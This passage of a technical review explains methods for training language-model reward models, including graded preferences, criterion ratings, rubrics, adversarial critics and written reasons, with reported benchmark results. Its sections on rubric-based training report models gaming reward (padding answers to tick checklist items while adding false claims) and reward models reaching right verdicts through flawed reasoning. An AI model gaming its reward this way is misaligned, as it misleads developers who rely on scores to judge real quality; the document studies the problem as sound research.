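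The grades also helped filter the data before training. Wang and colleagues dropped the 10% of pairs on which even the three closest grades were more than two steps apart. Putting these pairs back lowered the best model's score from 93.7 to 92.7, so filtering improved the score by as much as the weighted loss did. With plain choices, they could have counted how many annotators picked each answer, but not distinguished mild disagreements from sharp ones.

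The gain was much harder to detect when the researchers used each of the three losses in direct preference optimisation to train models that write answers. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 Turbo marks answers out of 10, the models scored 8.66 with plain choices, 8.58 with the margin and 8.74 with weighting. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts, they scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 respectively, with an uncertainty of nearly three points either way.

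### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

Subtracting one answer's rating from the other's also gives the strength of a preference. HelpSteer2 already had ratings on a five-point scale for the answers that annotators compared. Earlier comparisons of ratings and preferences had used different prompts and answers for each, or had derived the preferences from the ratings.

A reward model trained to predict helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, against 92.7 for the best preference model trained from scratch, which used graded preferences, and 91.5 for yes-or-no choices. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses everything the annotators recorded. Ratings did better here than in the Mechanical Turk experiments, where turning people's scores into comparisons usually gave more errors than asking them to compare. HelpSteer2 averaged several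 annotators' ratings for each answer, which reduces noise.

The strength of a preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, but annotators still preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases where both had the same rating. A five-point scale can't record small differences between two answers that both deserve a 3.

A model trained first on ratings and then on graded preferences scored 93.7, better than training on either alone. To check whether a second round of training was enough to explain the gain, the researchers converted the original ratings into pairs and used those in the second round instead. That model scored 92.9, no better than the ratings model. The improvement therefore came from asking annotators to compare the answers directly, not from the pair format.

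### Whether finer grades must help

Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect more grades to help. They turn each grade into a number *Z* between 0 and 1. With three options, "A is better" becomes 1, "the same" becomes 0.5 and "B is better" becomes 0. Their one assumption about labellers is that these numbers are right on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] = \text{the share of the population that prefers A}$$

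Liu and colleagues assume that the average label equals the share of people who prefer response A to response B. They call this the wisdom of the crowd, after a contest Francis Galton described in a 1907 article, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Individual guesses varied widely, but their average was within a pound of the truth. Suppose 80% of people prefer A. With yes-or-no labels, the assumption holds if 80% of labellers pick A. With three options, it holds if 60% mark A as better and 40% mark a tie, since a tie counts as 0.5 and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Liu and colleagues then train with the soft-label loss, using each label's value, *Z*, as the probability that A is better.

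Their theorem concerns Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of models can fit pure chance. To calculate it, a statistician gives each training example *i* a random sign εᵢ, either +1 or −1, and finds the model *h* in the family whose losses match the signs best:

$$\text{Rad} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_h \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i \,\text{loss}_i(h)\right]$$

A family that fits random signs well can also fit the accidents of a particular dataset, so a lower value gives a better guarantee for new data. Liu and colleagues prove that

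$$\text{Rad}(\text{exact shares}) \le \text{Rad}(\text{grades}) \le \text{Rad}(\text{yes-or-no labels})$$

The proof uses a weighted coin toss to turn any grade into a yes-or-no label. A grade of 0.75 becomes "A is better" three times out of four, so the average label is still 0.75. Because the soft-label loss is linear in *Z*, the loss for the grade equals the average loss over the coin tosses. The best match to an average can't be better than the average of the best matches, so using the grade directly can only lower the complexity or leave it the same. The theorem therefore guarantees that any graded scale that meets the assumption is at least as good as yes or no. It doesn't give the size of the improvement, which could be zero, or guarantee that every longer scale is better than every shorter one.

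The assumption is harder to accept for grades than for plain choices, because it treats the strength of a preference and the level of agreement as the same thing. If everyone agreed that A is slightly better, 100% of people would prefer A, but every label would be 0.75. This could happen under Wang and colleagues' guidelines, which used "slightly better" for minor differences and required annotators to choose the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. Liu and colleagues suggest defining the grades for labellers, so that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer A. This would fit the theorem, but labellers would have to predict other people's opinions instead of giving their own.

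The same words also mean different things in different projects. Wang and colleagues' annotators could use "slightly better" only if the two answers were equally correct, so the July mistake in answer B would have required a stronger grade. Unlike a fixed value of 0.75, learned thresholds can adjust to such differences between datasets.

In their experiments, Liu and colleagues generated labels with a model instead of collecting grades from people. They took a public set of about 80,000 pairs and used a strong existing reward model to calculate the probability of each preference. From these probabilities they generated yes-or-no, three-grade and five-grade labels that all satisfied their assumption. They then trained two small language models, with five runs for each kind of label, and measured accuracy on RewardBench.

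| Labels | Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Three grades | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Yes or no | 76.7% | 82.4% |

Adding a middle option produced most of the gain, and going from three grades to five added less than one point. On new pairs from the original dataset, all the differences were about half a point or less. With another common loss, the RewardBench gain from using five grades fell to less than one point. The test shows that training can use finer labels when they meet the assumption, but not that real labellers would meet it. The simulated labellers never confused one grade with the next.

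Developers often discard ties. Wang and colleagues, for instance, dropped the 22% of pairs whose average grade rounded to zero. Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of ties, varying their share from none to all while keeping the number of training pairs at 32,768. Models trained only on ties learned nothing, because giving every answer the same score fits such data perfectly. On new pairs from the original dataset, accuracy was 0.4 to 1.7 points higher with 25% to 75% ties than with none. On RewardBench, the effect was negative as often as positive.

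The clearest benefit of ties was that they limited exaggerated scores. Gemma's average loss against the exact probabilities was 6.48 without ties and 0.60 with 25% ties. Always predicting a 50% chance would have given a loss of 0.69, so Gemma's predictions without ties were far too confident, even though it ranked 94% of the pairs correctly.

### Asking which preference is stronger

Labellers who agree on the better answer may still disagree about whether it is "slightly better" or "better". Chittepu and colleagues avoid the scale by showing the labeller two pairs of answers and asking which preference is stronger. The labeller might see the summer pair next to two answers about cooking rice, and decide that the rice answers differ more in quality. This is still a yes-or-no label, but it records which difference is larger.

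The training loss uses the gap in the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger one:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(\Delta_{\text{stronger}} - \Delta_{\text{weaker}})$$

Training treats the weaker gap as a fixed number, because otherwise it could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. A developer no longer has to decide how many points "slightly better" is worth, because the margins come from the model's own scores and can take any value. Chittepu and colleagues tested the idea in direct preference optimisation, not with a separate reward model. To keep training stable, they limited the margin to between 0 and 10 and calculated it with a slowly changing copy of the model.

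The first test used labels generated from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models had scored the answers. A separate reward model then compared the trained models' answers with those of a model trained without margins. The new method won 62.4% of the time, and a margin equal to the difference in scores won 61.3%, a gap within the uncertainty. In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1 compared randomly matched preferences from a set of 5,000. The new method won 62.2% of the time and the score-based margin won 56.9%, but accuracy on RewardBench was about the same for every method.

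How the developer pairs the preferences also matters. One variant of the method paired every preference with two weaker ones, so that close calls appeared more often in training. Accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs rose from 71% to 80%, but the win rate fell to 57.8%. Accuracy stayed high even when the researchers replaced the labels with random ones, so the gain in accuracy probably came from the choice of pairs and not from information about strength.

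Chittepu and colleagues cite survey research in which people answered more consistently when comparing than when rating, but they did not test the method on human labellers. The method may be expensive, because a labeller who hasn't already read the material has to read two prompts and four answers to give one extra yes-or-no judgment. Someone who has just compared A with B can mark "slightly better" without further reading.

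## The case for judging named criteria separately

If a labeller marks response A "slightly better" than response B, the reward model's training data still doesn't record whether accuracy, style or safety decided it. Rating each criterion separately reduces this ambiguity.

The criteria behind people's choices also vary between communities. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out that the most upvoted comment in some Reddit communities is the funniest, while on Stack Exchange's mathematics site it tends to be the most correct. A reward model trained on both sets of votes would receive the same label for a funny comment and a correct one.

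Suppose a teacher and a student compare the two answers to the summer question, and both pick A.

| | Choice | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | A | A 5, B 3 | A 3, B 5 |
| Student | A | A 4, B 5 | A 5, B 3 |

The teacher finds A harder to follow but picks it because it is right. The student misses the mistake about July, gives B extra credit for its detail, and picks A because it is short. Their yes-or-no labels are identical, but their ratings differ on both criteria. A developer who sees the same answer marked 3 and 5 for accuracy also has a reason to check it.

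Without criterion ratings, a reward model can learn to give correctness and brevity equal weight. Suppose the model adds one weight to an answer's score if the answer is correct and another if it is short, and both weights start at zero. If it trains on a pair where the preferred answer is correct and short and the other is neither, every step raises both weights by the same amount. The model then scores a short, wrong answer and a long, correct one equally, and gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. Training on enough pairs like this second one would fix the problem without a new kind of label, so criterion ratings help most when such pairs are rare.

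### One reward model for each type of error

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had a model answer factual questions from a set of passages and asked annotators to mark errors in the text of its answers. Annotators marked irrelevant, repeated or incoherent text within a sentence, and wrong or unverifiable facts. They also noted whether the answer as a whole left out information.

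The researchers trained a separate reward model for each type of error. The relevance model returns +1 for a part of a sentence without an error and −1 for a part with one, and the factual model does the same for whole sentences. Missing information has no location, so the completeness model scores the entire answer, and it learned from pairs of answers with the Bradley–Terry loss. During reinforcement learning, the proposing model receives each reward at the point where the relevant piece of text ends:

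$$\text{reward at word } t = \sum_{k} w_k R_k(\text{piece of text that ends at } t) \; - \; \text{penalty for moving from the starting model}$$

Here *k* indexes the types of error and *w* is the weight of each. The researchers gave facts a weight of 0.5, so the July sentence in answer B would get −0.5 and every correct sentence +0.5. A single overall score would come only at the end of the answer, and the model would have to learn during training which sentence had lowered it.

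The same workers also gave plain preferences between answers, and the researchers trained an ordinary reward model on those. Both kinds of labelling took about six minutes per question, so the comparison holds labelling time equal, which most studies of feedback don't do. On 200 new questions, annotators found the answers from error-type training more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. They also found fewer factual errors and less irrelevant text in those answers. On overall quality, they preferred the answers from error-type training in 30.5% of cases and the other answers in 24.5%. That difference, 61 wins to 49, could easily be due to chance.

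Judging one quality at a time also gave labels that were easier to learn from. The completeness model predicted 70.9% of comparisons correctly, while the model trained on overall preferences predicted 57.2%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The workers agreed with each other more on specific errors than on overall preferences.

Some of the benefit may come from showing where an error is, though, rather than from naming its type. The question-answering test changed both at once. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a model on only one criterion, avoiding toxic text. Scoring toxicity after each sentence instead of once at the end lowered the toxicity of the model's output from 0.130 to 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1.

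The weights had a large effect on the answers. The researchers varied the weight on relevance, kept the other two fixed, and measured the results with the reward models.

| Weight on relevance | Text without relevance errors | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 64% | 76% | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 51% | 82% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 43% | 86% | 0.24 |

Answers at the lowest weight were also 46% longer than at the highest. These criteria conflict because a model can avoid irrelevant text by writing less and avoid omissions by copying more of the passages. When the researchers removed the relevance model, the proposing model copied long stretches. Wu and colleagues reasonably present the weights as a way to adapt a model to different users, but they also mean that a developer has to choose a balance.

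### Rating fixed attributes and weighting them

Another design uses the same short list of attributes for every answer, as HelpSteer2 does with its five ratings. The reward model learns to predict each rating *s*, and the developer combines them:

$$r = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

A developer can set the weights directly or estimate them from people's choices. Suppose accuracy has weight *w* and clarity has weight 1 − *w*. The teacher's ratings put A ahead by 2*w* − 2(1 − *w*), or 4*w* − 2, so A wins if *w* is above one half. The student's ratings put A ahead by 2(1 − *w*) − *w*, or 2 − 3*w*, so A wins if *w* is below two thirds. A weight of 0.6 therefore reproduces both choices. With more data, a developer could estimate the weights by logistic regression, using the differences in ratings to predict which answer people choose. But this requires yes-or-no labels as well as ratings, and it finds the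 priorities of the average labeller, who may give safety less weight than the developer wants.

Someone who likes an answer may rate it higher on every criterion, and ratings that move together make each criterion's weight harder to estimate. In ordinary linear regression, if the differences in accuracy and clarity ratings have a correlation of 0.9, the developer needs about five times as much data to estimate each weight as precisely as with uncorrelated ratings. Setting the weights by hand doesn't remove the problem, because weights of 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.3 on correctness put a total weight of 0.6 on whatever the two have in common.

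*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* describes two methods, Controllable Preference Optimization and Rewards-in-Context, that put the desired ratings into the proposing model's input. Users can then ask for a different balance among the criteria without retraining the model.

### Asking many yes-or-no questions

*RLBFF*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, avoids rating scales. Wang and colleagues argue that labellers' inconsistent use of scales is an even bigger problem for a single quality than for an overall rating. It is hard to tell "concise" from "very concise", but easier to say whether an answer is concise at all. Their reward model therefore takes a prompt, one answer and a stated principle, such as "accuracy of information", and predicts whether the answer satisfies it. This produces structured feedback entirely from yes-or-no labels, with the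 extra detail coming from the number of questions asked.

The annotators didn't answer these questions directly. They had written comments of 50 to 250 words on the answers in HelpSteer3, which has 40,821 prompts with two answers each. The researchers turned the comments into labels in four steps:

- A language model, DeepSeek V3, listed the principles in each comment, quoted the supporting words, and marked each principle as satisfied, not satisfied or partly satisfied.
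- The researchers removed principles whose quotation did not match the comment, and all mentions of "helpfulness", which they considered an overall verdict.
- They dropped the 13.8% of principles marked as partly satisfied.
- They kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same answer had raised a similar one.

The last step was by far the strictest, leaving about 100,000 of the original 1.2 million principles. Merging those that annotators shared reduced the total to 33,000, with 1,414 different wordings. Three volunteers checked a sample of 126, and their majority verdict matched the extracted label 88.9% of the time.

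The researchers then trained Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, to answer "Yes" or "No", and defined the reward as

$$r = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$$

An answer with a 90% chance of "Yes" gets a reward of log 9, or about 2.2, and one with a 50% chance gets zero. The method was compared with a Bradley–Terry model trained on preferences between the same answers, and with another model trained only on whether an answer was helpful. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in which one answer is objectively correct.

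| Training and testing | RM-Bench | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences between answers | 78.5% | 89.2% | 64.2% | 68.9% |
| Helpfulness only | 79.9% | 85.3% | 72.2% | 71.4% |
| Many principles, always tested on "accuracy of information" | 81.9% | 85.3% | 79.6% | 70.9% |
| Many principles, with one chosen for each type of test question | 83.6% | 85.5% | 80.5% | 76.3% |

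In the hard pairs of RM-Bench, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The preference model's accuracy falls by 25 points between easy and hard pairs, while the accuracy of the model with chosen principles falls by only 5. This strongly supports the claim that overall preferences mix style with accuracy. However, the helpfulness model achieved about half the improvement on hard pairs without any named criteria, perhaps because it learned from verdicts that all three annotators agreed on.

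The result in the last row also depends on information that the preference model did not get. The researchers supplied a principle for each category of test question. For JudgeBench's reasoning questions, they used "ethical compliance", which has little to do with reasoning. This suggests that they may have chosen it for its score. When the same principle is used throughout, the advantage over the helpfulness model on JudgeBench disappears. In a smaller experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, the approach using principles beat the one using preferences by only 1.1 points on each benchmark.

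Wang and colleagues also built PrincipleBench, a set of 487 pairs that differ on a stated quality such as clarity or repetition. On these pairs, the new model scored 91.6% and the preference model 89.5%, a difference of about ten pairs. A version that writes out its reasoning before answering scored only 83.8% on PrincipleBench, but it reached 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, the highest JudgeBench score recorded at the time.

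The researchers used the reasoning version to train Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. Its score on the second version of Arena Hard rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 after training with the preference model. The gain is large, but the two reward models differed in more than their labels. The reasoning version takes over a hundred times as long to judge an answer, so the gain may come as much from reasoning as from principles.

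### Rubrics written for each prompt

"Accuracy of information" applies to almost any answer. A rubric, by contrast, is a checklist for one prompt, and can name the facts that a good answer needs. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, usually with a reference answer to work from. Another language model then judged the proposing model's answers against them. A rubric for the summer question might look like this:

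| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the Earth's axis is tilted | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains that the Sun is higher and the days are longer | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses an everyday comparison | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids false claims about the Earth's distance from the Sun | 0.9 | Yes | No |

The reward is the total weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight of all four criteria. A gets 2.6/2.9, or 0.90, and B gets 0.69. With equal weights, both would get 0.75. The weights come from Gunjal and colleagues, who set them by hand for criteria labelled essential, important, optional and pitfall.

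A weighted sum also lets B make up for a false statement with other merits. *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for training models that answer questions about images, gives credit only for positive criteria and cancels all of it if a pitfall is confirmed. Under this rule, A would score 1.7/2.0, or 0.85, and B would score 0. The rule is sensible for a dangerous medical error but harsh for a slip about July.

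Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with different rewards to find out whether rubrics work better than a single overall mark. They tested the resulting models on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors.

| What the judge received, besides the question and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
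| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The rubric added 8.1 points when no reference answer was available and 4.2 points when one was. In every row, however, the judge read the rubric and then gave a single score from 1 to 10. This did better overall than the weighted sum of separate scores, so a list of criteria can improve a judgment even if the criteria are not scored separately.

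A generic list of criteria, identical for every prompt, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. Removing the importance labels did not lower the score, which was 38.8% without them and 37.2% with the full rubric. The choice of criteria therefore seems to matter more than their exact weights, at least when a language model combines them. The HealthBench results need some caution because that benchmark also scores answers with rubrics, which favours a model trained on them. The relative gain over a plain overall mark was up to 31% on HealthBench, but 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

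### Passing the checklist without improving

A proposing model can learn to satisfy the criteria without giving better answers. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports that some models in early experiments wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, investigated the problem in detail in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

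They first looked for mistakes by the judge. During training on medical questions, they had three stronger models check the criteria that the judge newly counted as satisfied. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger judge. The most common mistake, about a third of the total, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* recommends criteria that each cover a single point, which should prevent many of these mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so some of the reward in their training may have been unearned.

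The second problem was the rubric itself, and a better judge did not solve it. Three leading language models compared the original model's answers with its answers after medical training with the stronger judge. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the original's on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 after training, but accuracy fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

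Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what rubrics tend to include. About 90% of the weight in theirs went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to errors it should avoid or claims the judge had to verify. A rubric writer can easily list the facts that belong in an answer about the seasons, but not every false statement a model might add. Longer answers met more of the criteria for what to include, but they also contained more false claims. Adding pitfalls to the rubric may not help. Gunjal and colleagues found the same HealthBench score with and without them, and suspect that a language model doesn't anticipate the right mistakes.

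These results are strong reason to be wary of long checklists, but they are not evidence that a single overall score is safer. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training setup only once and did not train a comparison model on overall scores. The judges without a rubric were also language models, not people.

### Letting annotators name the criteria

If nobody can write a complete list in advance, annotators could add criteria when they need them. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, tried this with robots. An annotator watches two videos of a robot plating toast, names qualities such as speed or hygiene, and picks the better video on each. One reward model learns from all of these choices by reading the name of the quality along with the video:

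$$\text{loss} = -\sum_k \log \sigma\big(r(\text{better video on } k \mid k) - r(\text{other video} \mid k)\big)$$

The robot's controller then learns which movements go with which scores. When the robot is in use, an operator asks for high scores on the qualities that matter. No formula combines the scores, but the operator still has to choose the targets.

The researchers compared the method with overall preferences. For most tasks they collected about as many overall preferences as separate judgments, and for folding shorts they spent more annotation time on the overall preferences. Each method had 20 attempts per task.

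| Task | Success with overall preferences | Success with separate criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 77% | 94% |
| Plate toast | 10% | 70% |
| Fold shorts | 30% | 55% |
| Put a cube in a chosen bowl | 19% | 81% |

The most striking result came from the toast task, where one robot might pick up the toast with its fingers, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula and drops it. Annotators found it hard to say which was better overall, but easy to say which was cleaner. The bowl task suits separate criteria by design, since each bowl has its own score and an overall preference gives the operator no way to ask for a different bowl. In a simulated task of putting two objects in boxes, the methods were close, at 84% and 79%.

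Judging the criteria separately also took a little over half as long per label. Watching the videos takes most of the time, and an annotator who has watched them once can answer several questions.

The evidence for judging criteria separately is stronger than the evidence for letting annotators invent them. Torne and colleagues fixed the list of criteria in advance for three of the four real tasks. Only the annotators for the toast task wrote their own, and they produced 41 different names for qualities across 295 pairs of videos. The researchers then reduced these to five for the controller.

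### Looking for the criterion that fails

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, do without a list. They count an answer as correct only if it satisfies every possible criterion, so a single failure is enough to reject it. A second language model, the critic, tries to find that failure:

$$\max_{\text{proposing model}} \; \min_{\text{critic}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{prompt}, \text{answer}, \text{criterion})\big]$$

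*R* is 1 if the answer satisfies the criterion the critic picked and 0 if it fails. For answer B, a good critic would point to the sentence about July. An outside check, such as searching Wikipedia or running a computer program, settles whether the critic is right. Training rewards the critic if it is right and the proposing model if it is not. Nobody has to set weights, but a trivial failure counts as much as a fatal one.

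The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to write eight-sentence biographies and measured the share of statements that were correct.

| Training method | Correct statements | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | None |
| Reward model that combines fixed attributes into one score | 72.3% | None |
| Checking every statement | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Critic | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The critic matched the results of checking every statement while using less than a fifth as many checks. In programming, where nobody can list every test that a program should pass, it beat a method with a fixed set of tests by less than one point on average. However, it used only 2,000 training problems, compared with about 22,000 for the other method.

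The critic has to keep learning. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues froze it in the biography task, 82.5% of a smaller proposing model's statements were still correct, but partly because the model wrote fewer of them. Its average number of correct statements per biography fell from 19.6 to 17.8, whereas it rose to 21.6 with a critic that kept learning. In programming, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42% to 34% as the proposing model learned to avoid the faults the critic tested for. A model can learn to avoid the faults listed on a fixed checklist in the same way.

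The outside check matters just as much. When random verdicts replaced it, training made the biographies slightly less accurate. A program can look up when the Earth is closest to the Sun, but a person still has to judge whether the torch comparison makes the seasons easier to understand.

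## The case for written reasons when training a reward model

A written reason can show which sentence in an answer was wrong, but a reward model has to return a single score, and the Bradley–Terry loss uses only which answer was preferred, not the reason.

Written reasons can help in three ways. Developers can train the reward model to produce the reasons people give, so that it learns to detect what those people noticed. The model can also write its own reason before it scores an answer, even if it was never trained on reasons written by people. Finally, developers can use people's reasons to check the labels, then train on the labels alone.

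A reward model trained on human reasons usually writes its own reasons when it scores. If it beats an ordinary reward model, the gain may come from information that only the annotators had, from extra computation, or both. A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for every word, so writing two hundred words first lets it do far more calculation before it reaches a score. Paying people to write reasons is necessary only for the gain that comes from their information.

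### Writing before scoring

In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner and colleagues (2024) had the reward model write a critique of each answer before scoring it. For answer B, the model might write that the Earth is closest to the Sun in January, not July, and then use that error in its scoring. Accuracy on RewardBench was higher than that of an ordinary reward model of the same size, by 4.65 percentage points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points at 70 billion. The models learned to write critiques from another language model's examples, so the gain reflects both the extra computation and whatever they learned from that model.

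*Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes GenRM, a method that prompts the model to judge whether the answer is correct and takes the score from the probability of "Yes". The *RLBFF* reward model gets its score in much the same way.

The reasoning reward models of 2025, such as RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM, compare two answers at length before choosing one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, point out that their training still relies largely on whether the final choice is correct. The usual procedure has three steps:

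- The model reads a prompt with two answers and writes several judgments, each a passage of reasoning that ends in a choice.
- A judgment earns 1 if its choice matches the person's label and 0 if it doesn't.
- Training subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. A positive result makes every word of that judgment more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

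If six of eight judgments on the summer question are for A, each of the six gets +0.58 and each of the other two gets −1.73.

Extra computation seems to help most where a model can work out the right answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, list RM-Bench results for both kinds of reward model, including these two:

| Reward model | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
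|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters, score only | 71.8% | 59.2% | 56.6% | 94.3% |
| RM-R1, 14 billion parameters, reasons first | 71.8% | 90.5% | 69.5% | 94.1% |

The smaller model is 31 points better at mathematics and no better at chat. Besides writing reasons, RM-R1 learned from different data and started from a language model that already reasoned well.

Small reasoning reward models can also do worse than ordinary ones. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared many reward models on seven tests that include a good deal of creative writing. RM-R1, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, averaged 57.6%, while three ordinary reward models with 8 billion parameters averaged between 65.7% and 68.7%.

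The quality of the written reasons matters too. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) tested the effect of adding critiques by various language models to a reward model's input. Compared with using no critiques, adding critiques from GPT-4 Turbo improved the results of a reward model built on a small Llama model on all five tests, while adding critiques from a small Llama 2 model worsened them on three.

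### Imitating people's reasons

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, trained a reward model on reasons that people had written. More than 50 annotators scored, ranked and explained answers to questions about images and videos, which produced over 120,000 comparison pairs. The training loss has two parts:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_t \log P(c_t \mid \text{prompt, answer, earlier words of } c) \; - \; \log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}, c_{\text{chosen}}) - r(\text{rejected}, c_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

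Here *c* is the person's reason. The first part trains the model to write that reason, word by word. The second is the Bradley–Terry loss, except that the scoring layer takes the reason as input along with the answer. The reason comes from the dataset during training and from the model afterwards. The annotators' comments were short, so the researchers told GPT-4o to expand them without adding anything speculative.

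| Training and testing | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Comparisons only, no written reasons | 75% |
| Human reasons as written | 79% |
| Human reasons expanded by GPT-4o | 85% |
| Expanded reasons, with the human reason supplied during the test | 93% |

The test had only 170 pairs, so the difference between 75% and 79% is about seven pairs and could be luck. The expanded reasons helped most with long answers, where accuracy rose from 70% to 100%, and with videos. Accuracy on short answers fell from 79% to 71%.

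These results don't separate the effect of the information in human reasons from the effect of the extra computation used to write reasons, because the model in the first row writes nothing before it scores. A model that writes reasons without having learned from human ones would have been a useful comparison. The last row shows how much a human reason can reveal, but a comment that an answer is wrong nearly gives away the verdict. A new answer also has no such comment.

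Writing several critiques and averaging the resulting scores adds still more computation. Ankner and colleagues explored this, but it lowered accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' tests because an occasional critique was wrong.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A reward model can also pick the better answer for a bad reason, and training on verdicts alone rewards it for doing so. In an example from Wang, Liu and colleagues, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose answer B, as the human expert had. The larger model, o3, found that A's advertisements broke the limit and never named the product, while o3-mini preferred B partly because its heading described the advertisements as under 100 characters and partly because B used emojis.

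With only two options, a guess is right half the time. Suppose a judge finds the real reason for some pairs and guesses on the rest. Its lucky guesses are then as common as its mistakes, so if its overall accuracy is *a*,

$$\text{share of right verdicts that are lucky} = \frac{1-a}{a}$$

If a reward model chooses between two responses and guesses at random when it can't tell which is better, then at 80% accuracy a quarter of its correct verdicts are luck. Wang, Wang and colleagues measured how often models are right by luck on HelpSteer3 by having Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the main points in each model's reasons with those in the annotators' comments.

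| Judge | Right verdicts | Right verdicts with flawed reasons | Lucky share if the judge guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 26% | 22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 34% | 24% |
| RM-R1, 7 billion parameters | 65% | 44% | 54% |

The measured rates are close enough to those in the last column that guessing could explain much of the problem. On mathematics problems, where a guess is very unlikely to be right, correct answers almost always came with sound working.

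Calling these reasons "flawed" is strict, though, because a valid point counts against the model if the annotators didn't mention it. *RLBFF* showed that annotators of the same answer often mention different points. The figures would be easier to interpret alongside the rate at which one annotator's reasons match another's.

The stronger evidence is that training on verdicts can make the reasons worse. After training, Wang, Liu and colleagues' model found 21% of the points that people had made about HelpSteer3 answers, down from 25%. On creative writing, the share fell from 24% to 17%. Reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% of the total to 62%. The researchers call this "deceptive alignment", a term that usually means a model behaving well during training so that it can pursue another goal later. These results suggest only that careful checking earned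 no extra reward, not that the model had such a goal.

### Rewarding the right reason

The same researchers then used human reasons to decide the reward. A language model first splits each human comment into separate points and drops general remarks that cite no evidence. The reward model lists its own reasons in order of importance and gives its verdict. Another language model matches the two lists, with each reason allowed to match only one human point. The reward is

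$$\text{reward} = V \times \frac{1}{H}\sum_k M_k \, \frac{\text{matches among the first } k \text{ reasons}}{k}$$

*V* is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, *H* is the number of human points, and *M* is 1 if reason *k* matches a human point and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the annotator's comment on the summer question makes two points, that B is wrong about July and that its torch comparison is helpful. The model picks A and lists three reasons: B is wrong about July, A is better organised, and B's comparison helps. The first and third reasons match the annotator's, so the reward is (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. If the remark about organisation came first, the reward would fall to 0.58. If it were the only reason, the reward would be zero, even though the verdict is right.

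Wang, Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 on HelpSteer3 with either this reward or a reward for the verdict alone, and kept the rest of the training the same.

| Model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | Verdict | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| | Verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| 30 billion parameters | Verdict | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| | Verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

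The model's reasons also improved. They now included 37% of the annotators' points on HelpSteer3, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. On creative writing they included 25%, barely more than before any training, so the improvement carried over only weakly.

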